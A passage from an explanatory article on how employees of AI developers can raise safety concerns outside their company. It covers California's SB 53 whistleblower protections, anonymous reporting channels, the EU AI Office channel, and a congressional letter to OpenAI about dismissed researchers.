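The guidance did not have the force of a regulation, and regulators have since become less demanding. In October 2025 the OCC told small banks that it did not expect them to validate every model each year. Even at its strictest, the guidance relied on examiners to ask whether a bank's critics had any real influence, and AI developers have no such examiners.

### Ways to take a concern outside

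California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. It bars developers from punishing them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

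If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This would help employees in cases like those of October 2026, in which the company cites a breach of its rules and the employee suspects another motive. But it applies only if the employee reported something the law covers to a recipient the law lists.

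SB 53 does not list outside evaluators or journalists among the people to whom employees can make protected reports. It would therefore probably not protect a researcher for what he or she told METR, even if METR was investigating a serious incident at the company's request. A researcher who wanted protection could report the same facts to the attorney general, whose office may have nobody able to interpret them. Many useful remarks also concern problems that fall well short of a catastrophe. For example, an engineer may think that a monitor is unreliable but have no idea how much harm could follow.

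Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports, update the employee who made the report every month on any investigation, and brief directors and senior officers at least every quarter. In Europe, employees can use the AI Office's confidential channel. Anonymity offers limited protection when only five people know about a problem, because managers can often guess who reported it.

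The twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to say whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November. A promise would help, but OpenAI says it already doesn't fire people for raising concerns, and the three researchers dispute that. A written rule on what employees may tell an evaluator would be more useful, because both sides could consult it before talking. Anthropic already encourages its staff to talk freely to METR, but it could withdraw that permission. Legislators could make it permanent by adding approved evaluators to the list of people employees may tell under SB 53.
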